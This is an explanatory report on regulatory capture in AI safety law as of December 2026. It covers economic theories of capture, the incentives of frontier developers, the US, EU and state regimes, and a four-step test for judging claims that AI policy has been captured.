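# Regulatory capture and independent enforcement of AI safety rules

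## What regulatory capture is, and who makes and enforces AI safety rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on officials leads to policy or enforcement that goes against the public interest. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. His examples included trucking, oil and the licensed trades. The term now appears in many disputes over frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which companies count as frontier developers. AI safety rules are the duties that governments place on these companies to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems on its own.

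### The two-part test

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that contravenes the public interest and results from influence that industry exerted on policymakers through particular mechanisms. If a company lobbies for a rule and gets it, there is no capture if the rule benefits the public. If a legislature passes a bad law through its own confusion, with no company involved, that is a policy failure but not capture. Lobbying that fails to influence policymakers isn't capture either.

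So influence alone does not count as capture, partly because regulators need contact with the firms they regulate. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because it gives officials technical expertise and a view of what companies are doing. For example, an official who drafts a duty to report safety incidents has to learn what an incident looks like inside a developer's systems, and most of the people who know work for developers. A count of lobbyists or meetings therefore measures how exposed officials are to influence, but not whether they decided badly as a result.

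The mechanisms matter because they make up the causal half of the test. Companies can influence officials directly when they argue their case in formal proceedings, make donations, or benefit from the revolving door (the movement of staff between a regulator and the industry it regulates). They can also shape what officials know by setting the agenda, choosing which facts to release, or burying an agency in material. Wei and colleagues add "cultural capture", in which officials and executives share backgrounds, friends and assumptions, but concede that it is less clear-cut. Influence through academics, think tanks, the media or private standard-setters counts only if these intermediaries go on to change policy.

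The other half, the public interest, is harder to apply, and Wei and colleagues admit that it is often ill-defined. The older literature treats catastrophic accidents, financial downturns and monopolies as plainly against the public interest, but these are easiest to recognise once they have happened. Before an accident, people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about whether a light rule is a bad outcome. They could agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture occurred.

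### Entry barriers, weak rules and idle enforcers

Commentators on AI usually have Stigler's version of capture in mind, in which established firms support strict requirements, such as licences, that newcomers cannot afford. This is called entry-barrier capture because the requirements protect incumbents from new competitors. The standard example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares and admitted no new major carriers to the long-distance network between 1938 and deregulation in 1978.

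Weak-rule capture, by contrast, produces rules too lax to protect the public, or no rules. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Minerals Management Service, the US agency then in charge of offshore drilling, gave BP and dozens of other companies a blanket exemption from filing environmental impact statements. Its staff scientists said that when they found a high risk of an accident, the agency overruled and altered their reports.

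In enforcement capture, the rules are adequate, but officials do not apply them to the firms they cover. The US Department of Transportation found that in 2006 and 2007, managers at the Federal Aviation Administration had let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections. One inspector, Charalambe Boutris, said that he had tried to ground Southwest aircraft after finding cracks in the fuselage, but that supervisors friendly with the airline had stopped him.

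An accusation of capture is hard to act on unless it specifies the kind, because the remedies conflict. Loosening a rule helps reduce entry barriers but worsens capture that takes the form of weak rules. Neither loosening nor tightening a rule does much about industry influence over an inspector's supervisor. Wei and colleagues also count the institutional structure of regulation among the things industry can influence. On that view, a legislature can produce a captured outcome by its choice of enforcer, without changing the safety duties.

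### Why AI is prone to capture

Much of the concern stems from information asymmetry, meaning that a developer knows more about its models than the regulator does. The developer has the training records, the results of internal tests and the logs of what went wrong. A government can close part of the gap by testing models itself, but at present it often does so with the developer's permission. When CAISI, as the US government's testing centre was then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do. This access is valuable, but it depends on voluntary agreements, so officials who rely on it have a reason to stay on good terms with the firms that grant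 it.

There are also very few firms at the frontier. An old argument in economics holds that a handful of companies, each with a great deal at stake, can organise easily, while the public's stake is spread over millions of people who mostly won't. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this argument to technology law and expects the largest companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. In early August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported the meeting and the discontent of smaller labs. Closed meetings like this let companies influence the rules, which could lead to entry barriers, weak rules or sensible ones.

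Expertise is scarce outside the companies. Dickinson cites earlier legal scholarship which found that agencies lack the authority, skills and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively, so they turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the American government's institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, while the British one had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. Those figures are two years old, but the British case suggests that a government can get expertise if it decides to pay for it. Araujo and colleagues also report the criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, even if productive, might affect their impartiality.

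The pace of technological change makes these problems worse. Dickinson argues that regulators have to guess where the technology is going and write rules before the questions are settled. Formal rulemaking in the United States has also become so slow and legally risky that agencies often rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement instead. These are harder for outsiders to follow, but less so for a company with a permanent policy staff.

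Dickinson concludes that legislators should pass few laws aimed at AI and rely instead on general law, such as tort and fraud law, which judges develop case by case. This makes sense if entry-barrier capture is the main danger. It works poorly against weak-rule capture, because the absence of a rule may be what industry sought, and most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about rules that were too weak or missing. General law also tends to act after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm is a catastrophe. None of these conditions proves that capture has occurred, but they are reasons to expect attempts and to expect that officials will struggle to notice when one succeeds.

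### What developers publish about their own models

Because regulators know far less than developers, much of the public evidence about AI safety consists of documents the developers write. Three kinds are especially common.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. OpenAI uses this name, while Google calls its counterpart a model card. A safety framework is a policy that the developer publishes in advance and revises from time to time. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A risk report is a periodic written assessment of the dangers a developer's models pose and how well its safeguards contain them. It is due on a schedule rather than at a product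 launch, so it can cover models that the company uses internally but has not released.

In its framework, the company promises how it will act in future, and readers can compare its system cards and risk reports with the framework to see whether it kept that promise. But the company writes all of these documents itself. An outside evaluator (an organisation that tests models or reviews safety practices and is neither the developer nor part of the state) may contribute results, though the developer still decides what goes into its own documents.

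A voluntary disclosure is safety information that a developer publishes or hands over without a legal duty to do so. Whether these documents are voluntary depends on the jurisdiction and the date. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a transparency report, which resembles a short system card, when they release a new frontier model.

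### The regimes in December 2026

The table covers both binding law and voluntary arrangements. For the testing institutes, the last column gives the date the government announced the original body.

| Instrument | Does it bind developers? | Who enforces it | From what date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes, as EU law | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
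| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | Yes, as state law | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Yes, once its main duties begin | State attorney general, alongside an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No public body | Signed 29 September 2026 |
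| US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No; it tests under voluntary agreements | No enforcement role | November 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute) | No | No enforcement role | November 2023 |

The European entry has two dates because the duties began to apply a year before the Commission could enforce them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In California, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general brings cases and seeks penalties. Illinois legislators have taken up a bill on the same subject, SB 315.

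The White House Accord is a one-page document that President Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. Trump called the standards "morally binding", according to CBS News, in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They are not legally enforceable. The Accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US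 AI accord*, so each company has wide latitude over who examines it and how. The text allows that its measures might later become law.

A few days afterwards, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to make recommendations, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, so they are due by about the beginning of February 2027. The term comes from an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the order defines both terms the same way.

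The testing centre changed its name too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology that makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. The centre is also meant to serve as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Its dual role of evaluating companies and representing their interests invites suspicion, but the mandate alone doesn't show that the centre has been captured. Its legal status is also unsettled. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre by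 statute.

Araujo and colleagues found that the original American and British institutes, unlike the EU AI Office, had no regulatory powers. Enforcement capture is possible only when a body has the power to enforce rules. A company that wins over a testing institute without that power gains a kinder evaluation or a weaker standard, but no immunity from penalties, since the institute couldn't impose them.

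In the United States the binding rules therefore come from the states, and their future depends partly on whether federal law overrides them, which is called preemption. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of them. But no federal statute had overridden them by the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state frontier laws cover. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November that more protective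 state laws should stay in force.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but their AI policy is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. States may act before Congress does. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill that would require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents. He objects to the federal proposal's three-year preemption clause. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses.

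## Working out what each developer gains or loses from a safety rule

Schruers says that inconsistent state requirements fall hardest on smaller businesses. Readers can check this claim about who bears a cost without knowing whether he is sincere. A developer's likely position on a safety rule depends on how much compliance would add to its current spending, how much the rule would cost its rivals, whether the rule would bring it legal protection or more customers, and who would enforce it. Economists have studied this kind of calculation since the 1970s.

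### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry can use the state's powers to tax, forbid and compel to get subsidies, keep out newcomers, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. A cash subsidy is less attractive because it draws in new firms, which then claim a share. He used this to explain why American oil refiners had import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, instead of a subsidy.

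The public tolerates rules that favor a few companies because each person loses so little. Suppose a rule moves $300 million a year from 100 million households to three companies. Each company gains $100 million and will pay for lawyers and lobbyists to keep the rule. Each household loses $3, which is too little to justify the time it would take to find out that the rule exists. A politician who refuses the companies therefore faces determined opposition from all three and gains little support from voters.

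Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. The limits were looser where more farmers owned trucks, where the railroads' average haul was long (trucks competed mainly on short hauls) and where the roads were better. His evidence on occupational licensing was weaker, and over half of the relationships he estimated were not statistically significant. But veterinarians, whose customers were mostly livestock farmers, got licensing later in states with more livestock, which suggests that organised customers can resist licensing. Many of the AI developers' customers are large companies that could resist rules in the same way.

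Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is too strong, and ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The standard correction is Sam Peltzman's 1976 paper, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*. In his model, the regulator wants political support, which rises with the industry's profits but falls as consumers pay higher prices. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose more support among consumers than it gains from the industry. The price usually settles between the competitive level, which consumers prefer, and the monopoly level, which the industry prefers.

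An official writing AI rules also has to satisfy several groups, including developers, their business customers, safety advocates and voters who have read about the latest incident. Peltzman's theory implies that the official will shift towards a group that becomes angrier or better organised. After an accident, a rule that developers could have blocked a year earlier might pass, even if it would cost them no more or less than before.

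### How a fixed cost affects large and small firms

Peltzman later pointed out that a rule can do good and still weaken competition, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and established drug companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make American banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the market.

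The fixed part of a safety rule's cost weighs more heavily on small developers because it is the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year for testing staff, security and reports. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 20% for a company with $100 million, or 500 times the share. If both earned a 15% profit margin before the rule, the large company's profit falls from $7.5 billion to $7.48 billion, while the small company goes from a $15 million profit to a $5 million loss.

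The large company doesn't necessarily gain, because it has also lost $20 million. At a 15% margin, it needs about $133 million in new revenue to earn that back, which is more than the small company's entire sales. Driving out one minor rival is therefore a poor reason to support the rule, but driving out ten, or one that would have grown very large, might be a good one.

The large company can gain from the rule if it already does most of what the rule requires. If it voluntarily spends $18 million a year on the same tests, the rule costs it only another $2 million, which is less than the $13 million in new revenue. We should therefore expect established developers to be most in favor of rules that copy their own practice.

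Legislators can spare small firms by exempting companies below a revenue threshold. This is harder to do with thresholds based on a model's characteristics. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover many more models later, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He would regulate the company instead of the model.

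### When an agency has a reason to stay silent

Stigler and Peltzman focus mainly on what officials decide, but an AI regulator might also learn something alarming and keep it quiet. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, a 1988 working paper by Laffont and Tirole that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 1991, models this problem with a legislature, an agency and a firm.

In their model, the firm is a monopoly that knows whether it can produce cheaply, but the legislature doesn't. The legislature therefore has to leave an efficient firm some extra profit, or the firm would pretend to be inefficient and make less effort to cut costs. The agency investigates and sometimes finds proof that the firm is efficient. If it reports the proof, the legislature takes the extra profit away. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide it by claiming to have found nothing, and then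 the firm keeps the profit. The firm's stake is the profit it would lose if the agency reported the proof, and it is willing to spend up to that amount to prevent the report.

Buying silence is wasteful, though. Outright bribes are uncommon, and Laffont and Tirole list other favours, such as a later job, friendly relations, an absence of public criticism, or help for the politicians who oversee the agency. These cost the firm more than they are worth to the officials. Let λ stand for the waste, so that the firm spends 1 + λ dollars to provide a benefit worth one dollar. If the agency earns a reward R for revealing what it found, the firm has to spend (1 + λ) × R to make silence equally attractive. The agency therefore stays honest when

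R ≥ stake ÷ (1 + λ).

Suppose an AI regulator's tests show that a new model is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems, and the developer would lose $500 million in profit if the finding came out and delayed the release. If half of any side payment is lost, the developer spends $2 to deliver $1, so λ is 1 and the reward must be at least $250 million. If the reward were only $200 million, the developer could match it by spending $400 million and still be $100 million better off.

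The $250 million figure is better read as a measure of the temptation that the rest of the design has to remove, because no government pays its testers that much for a report. Laffont and Tirole also count an official's sense of public service as part of λ, because a conscientious official is expensive to win over. The table shows how the required reward falls when the legislature changes the other two quantities.

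| Design | Developer's stake | Share of side payment lost | Reward needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $500 million | 50% | $250 million |
| Smaller stake | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Costlier side deals | $500 million | 80% | $100 million |
| Both changes | $100 million | 80% | $20 million |

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce the firm's stake in the regulator's decisions. In their model, the legislature does this by giving the firm a contract closer to simple repayment of its costs, which leaves less extra profit to protect but also weakens the firm's reason to be efficient. An AI law could reduce a developer's stake by letting the regulator restrict one dangerous function instead of holding back a whole model, but this milder consequence would also be a weaker deterrent.

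A second source of information lowers the developer's stake without weakening the rule. If there is a 60% chance that the finding will come out anyway, through another tester or an employee, the developer's stake in the agency's silence falls to 40% of $500 million, or $200 million, and the required reward falls to $100 million.

Rules on gifts and later employment make side deals more expensive by raising λ. Laffont and Tirole warn that limits on later employment also have drawbacks, because industries compete for a small supply of experienced people. Rewarding disclosure means giving the agency a larger budget, promotions or public credit for what it reveals. Stigler made the related suggestion that the way to change a commission was to reward its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry. But officials who earn credit for alarming findings may exaggerate them. The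 model excludes this because its agency can only show or hide proof, whereas a test of an AI system often leaves room for judgement.

The model also qualifies Peltzman's picture of groups that balance each other. An agency has power because it can hide information from the legislature, so the groups with the most influence over it are those that benefit when the legislature is uninformed. Two such groups can together leave the legislature less informed. In Laffont and Tirole's example, a firm wants to protect its profit and an environmental group wants to limit output, and both do better if the legislature never learns how efficient the firm is. A developer that wants a bad test result hidden and a campaign group that wants a reassuring one hidden could have the same effect.

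Laffont and Tirole assume that the legislature serves the public, which they admit is an oversimplification. If companies also influence legislators, for example through election spending, the legislators who set the agency's rewards may not want the agency to be honest.

### Predicting positions before reading statements

The important division among AI companies is between developers that keep their models on their own servers and sell access, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Companies that sell chips have different interests from both. The table gives a rough forecast, based on the ideas above, of what each group would want if it cared only about money.

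| Type of company | Duties that cost it little | Duties that cost it a lot | Expected position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer selling access | Tests and reports it already produces | Release delays that its rivals escape | Supports federal rules that also cover open-weight models |
| Open-weight developer | Tests and documents completed before release | Monitoring users or withdrawing a model | Seeks exemptions, or duties that fall on users |
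| Small developer | Duties that begin above a revenue threshold | Fixed annual costs | Supports thresholds and opposes licences |
| Chip maker | Duties on how customers use AI | Limits on training or exports | Prefers liability to limits on computing power |

Anthropic belongs in the first row. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in mid-2026 for "more serious and binding regulation of AI", comparable to that of cars, aircraft and drugs, according to an October opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *Of course the government should regulate AI*. One model he proposed was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before they carry passengers and can ground aircraft afterwards.

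Whether such an approval system would help Anthropic depends on which developers it covers. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A three-month approval process that applied only to closed American models would use up about three-quarters of that lead. If it applied to everyone, the lead would stay the same. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want open-weight rivals included. Tom's Hardware also cites a July Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models.

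But narrow self-interest doesn't easily explain Anthropic's position. An agency modelled on the FAA could stop Anthropic from deploying its own models, and a company at the frontier would often be the first to face a new test. Anthropic has also changed its mind about timing. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Amodei responded to a California bill by arguing that the immaturity of AI testing was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Anthropic may have changed its mind because tests have improved and models have become more dangerous, or because it can now afford more regulation. Either way, the forecast of a rule's economic effects is the same.

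In June 2026, OpenAI published a "blueprint for democratic governance" of frontier AI, which proposed the federal testing centre, then still called CAISI, as the "primary institution" for American oversight. A developer would have commercial reasons to prefer a single federal body to fifty state attorneys general, especially one that has relied on companies' cooperation for access to their models. The Los Angeles Times column warns that the centre could end up serving the industry, and compares the proposal to Sam Bankman-Fried's 2022 campaign to have cryptocurrency regulated by the underfunded Commodity Futures Trading Commission instead of the more aggressive Securities and Exchange Commission.

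The comparison shows why a company might care who enforces the rules, but not whether the centre is a bad choice. The centre has more experience of testing frontier models than any other US civilian agency, so someone with no stake in OpenAI might also choose it. It is better to judge a proposal by whether it would give the centre the power to demand access and a budget that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that he favoured a "lighter touch", which suggests that the company wants less regulation than "oversight" might imply.

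Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia prefer to rely on competition and liability, which suits both companies. Nvidia sells chips to many competing developers, so anything that slows training threatens its sales. Meta has released open-weight models, which it can't supervise once people have downloaded them. Liability costs a company little until someone is harmed, sues and proves the cause, though the bill may then be very large.

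Some of the industry's strongest critics also want to rely on existing liability law. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, argues that policymakers should start with existing laws, including product liability and tort law. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, wants prosecutors and civil enforcers to investigate the harms that OpenAI describes as unintended. They expect liability to restrain the companies, while an executive who supports it might expect it not to. Knowing who stands to gain doesn't tell us who is right about how strong liability law is.

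Open-weight developers object to safety rules partly because they can't meet some common requirements. Ball notes that they often can't monitor how people use their models, and can't guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone with the model can remove them, often with very little computing power. A rule requiring continuous monitoring could amount to a ban on open release. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, thinks influential people in American AI have tried to portray open models as inherently less secure. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute fears that governments will let the large companies form a "safety cartel".

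These objections also serve commercial interests. Wei and colleagues question whether accusations of capture are sincere when they seem to serve the accuser's interests. Their examples from 2023 include statements by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Open release also carries a real risk, because people already modify open-weight models to stop them refusing harmful requests and publish the modified versions. If a ban on open release would prevent serious harm, its benefit to OpenAI isn't a sufficient reason to reject it.

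The White House Accord is much weaker evidence of what companies want. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia all signed it despite their different interests in regulation, as we would expect with a document that no one can enforce.

### Are safety rules especially open to capture?

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), Thomas Metcalf argued that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he worries that powerful incumbents will use the rules for economic or political advantage, and that captured rules could themselves cause harm and injustice. Dickinson, who cites Metcalf on this vulnerability, adds that large technology companies can use public fear to gain protection from competitors.

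Safety rules are probably more exposed to capture than rules on other subjects. A legislator who votes against a precaution risks being blamed for a disaster, so a demanding rule is hard to oppose even if it does little. Officials who turn to the leading companies for expertise are also likely to hear recommendations that match what those companies already do. In the earlier example, already following similar practices reduced the large company's extra cost from $20 million to $2 million.

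One reply is that compliance costs hardly matter as a barrier to entry in an industry where a training run can cost billions. Money, chips and skilled staff already keep most companies out, and a newcomer that can raise $2 billion to train a model will not be stopped by compliance costs of $20 million a year, 1% of that sum. This reply is strong for a rule that covers only frontier models, which come from those few expensive runs.

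This reply weakens as costs fall. Ball estimated in 2025 that any given AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $2 billion to develop today will cost $200 million next year and $20 million the year after. If the law still applies to every model with that capability, complying for one year would then cost as much as the training. The reply also doesn't hold for licences, because an official who can refuse permission can keep out a newcomer however much money it has raised. Nor does it hold for companies that adapt existing models without paying for a large training run, if the rule covers them too.

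The reply doesn't apply to weak rules, which most of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues considered the greater danger. The experts' examples fit Stigler's theory as well as licences do. A company might seek an exemption for itself, or try to have duties moved from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. The experts also described attempts to weaken the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Metcalf's warning is therefore a reason to examine who gains from each clause of a safety law, including the exemptions, rather than a reason to prefer having no law.

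### Why a motive doesn't settle the argument

Self-interest does not show that a position is wrong or insincerely held. Drug approval favours large companies but also keeps dangerous drugs off the market. Loke believes the American developers calling for a slower pace have both safety concerns and commercial worries. Von Thun, who opposes letting them write the rules, thinks many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held".

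The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the older "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The name comes from laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The theory explains how a rule can attract a powerful coalition, but the bootleggers' profits don't prove the Baptists were wrong about alcohol.

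A company's motive affects how much we learn from its position on a rule. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule is good for the public. A company that would profit from the rule has a 90% chance of supporting it if it is good and an 80% chance if it is bad. When the company announces its support, your estimate should rise only to about 53%, because you would probably have heard the same announcement either way. Suppose instead that the rule would cost the company money, and that it has a 40% chance of supporting a good rule and a 10% chance of supporting a bad one. Its support should then raise your estimate to 80%. The company's support doesn't count against the rule in either case.

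General statements in favour of regulation are also weak evidence, because they commit a company to very little. Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", and fifteen months later he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. He may have had a good argument against that provision, but his opposition to a specific duty was better evidence of what OpenAI was willing to accept than his support for regulation in general.

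## How to test a claim that AI policy has been captured

A company's motives show where capture might occur, but showing that it has occurred requires evidence of what officials did and why. Most accusations offer much less, as Carpenter and Moss complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They compare the usual accusation to suspecting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them argue a few days before the death. The argument is a good reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

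In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view of things. His letter is one of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the field, and scholars cite it to show that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected them to.

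### The four steps

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a result or process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This is stricter than the two-part definition that Wei and colleagues use, which doesn't require a repeated pattern. Carpenter and Moss derive three requirements from their definition and insist on ruling out other explanations. This gives a test with four steps:

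1. Say what the public interest requires, without reference to what the industry wants.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry tried to cause this change, and did enough to have plausibly caused a substantial part of it.
4. Rule out other explanations for the change.

The account of the public interest in the first step must be one that evidence or argument could prove wrong. "AI policy should benefit humanity" is useless because every side can claim to satisfy it. "Developers should have to tell the state about serious safety incidents within days" is better, because someone can argue that the reports wouldn't be worth the effort, and anyone can check whether a law requires them. It's best to write this account down before comparing drafts of a law, because the comparison might otherwise influence it.

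Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that we could define the public interest using statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works well for testing whether enforcement has been captured. If a law requires developers to publish a safety framework, for example, we can judge the enforcer by whether it acts against a company that hasn't published one. The method works badly when people disagree about what the law should say, as in most disputes over AI so far. A statute is also a poor standard if the industry influenced its wording.

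The second step needs a baseline, such as the previous law, an earlier draft, or no law at all. Carpenter and Moss call capture "weak" if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be without any. Capture is "strong" if the public would be better served by scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. A weakened AI law may therefore need repair instead of repeal. Finding a company that gained isn't enough to show capture, because nearly every regulation shifts money from some people to others. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find them.

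For the third step, the best evidence would show that a company asked for a particular change, that officials had not planned to make it, and that they then made it. Letters, successive drafts, meeting records and testimony can help. Public statements are less reliable. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. They also describe how Cédric O, a former French official known for criticising the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU AI Act. This shows that he wanted the exemption and lobbied for it, but we would need more evidence to show that he changed the final text.

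Accusers most often skip the fourth step, ruling out other explanations. Carpenter and Moss discuss an American limit on cotton dust in factories, which large firms stopped trying to change once they had complied with it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. But the rule might also have survived through inertia, because any American policy is difficult to change, or because the public liked it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) names other possibilities. Officials may be representing their constituents, they may have good reasons to give some firms' circumstances more weight, or the public and the industry may want the same thing.

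Very few claims pass all four steps. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, probably comes closest, but even there they find it hard to prove that airlines caused the policy. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely document an attempt to harm the public, but they think false accusations are the more common error today.

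Someone designing a regulator shouldn't wait for this level of proof before taking precautions. The evidence needed should depend on the remedy. A plausible suspicion justifies publishing records of officials' meetings with developers, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. Abolishing an agency or repealing a safety law because of capture requires much stronger evidence.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

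Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Ten interviewees mentioned influence through academia, and nine mentioned information management, in which companies withhold facts or release only the favourable ones.

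Agenda-setting can be hard to notice because it affects which questions officials ask. Companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and they published their own safety policies, which some interviewees thought would become the default for legislation. They also steered discussions towards technical details. A former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military on the basis of its own statistics, which it knows better and can produce more easily.

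Most interviewees nevertheless did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues. The interviews also show why the first step of the test is difficult. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, privacy, fairness and legal certainty. Only preventing harm was named almost unanimously, in 15 of the 17 interviews.

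These numbers are counts of the experts who mentioned something, so they don't measure how well it works. The sample was small and not random. Wei and colleagues found some interviewees through people they knew, and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviews predate all the binding laws now in force for frontier developers, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

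In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and searched 100 news articles for them, with two people reading each article. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. Common mechanisms included disregarding existing laws, interpreting them in contentious ways, and promoting favourable accounts of AI. The most frequent argument against regulation, that it stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

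The 89% figure can't be generalized to AI news in general because of how Birhane and colleagues chose their 100 articles. They took 25 from a collection they had built around capture and 75 from Reuters coverage of periods around major AI summits and the negotiation of the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The first two readers to label each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, and dropped a label if one of them still found the evidence insufficient.

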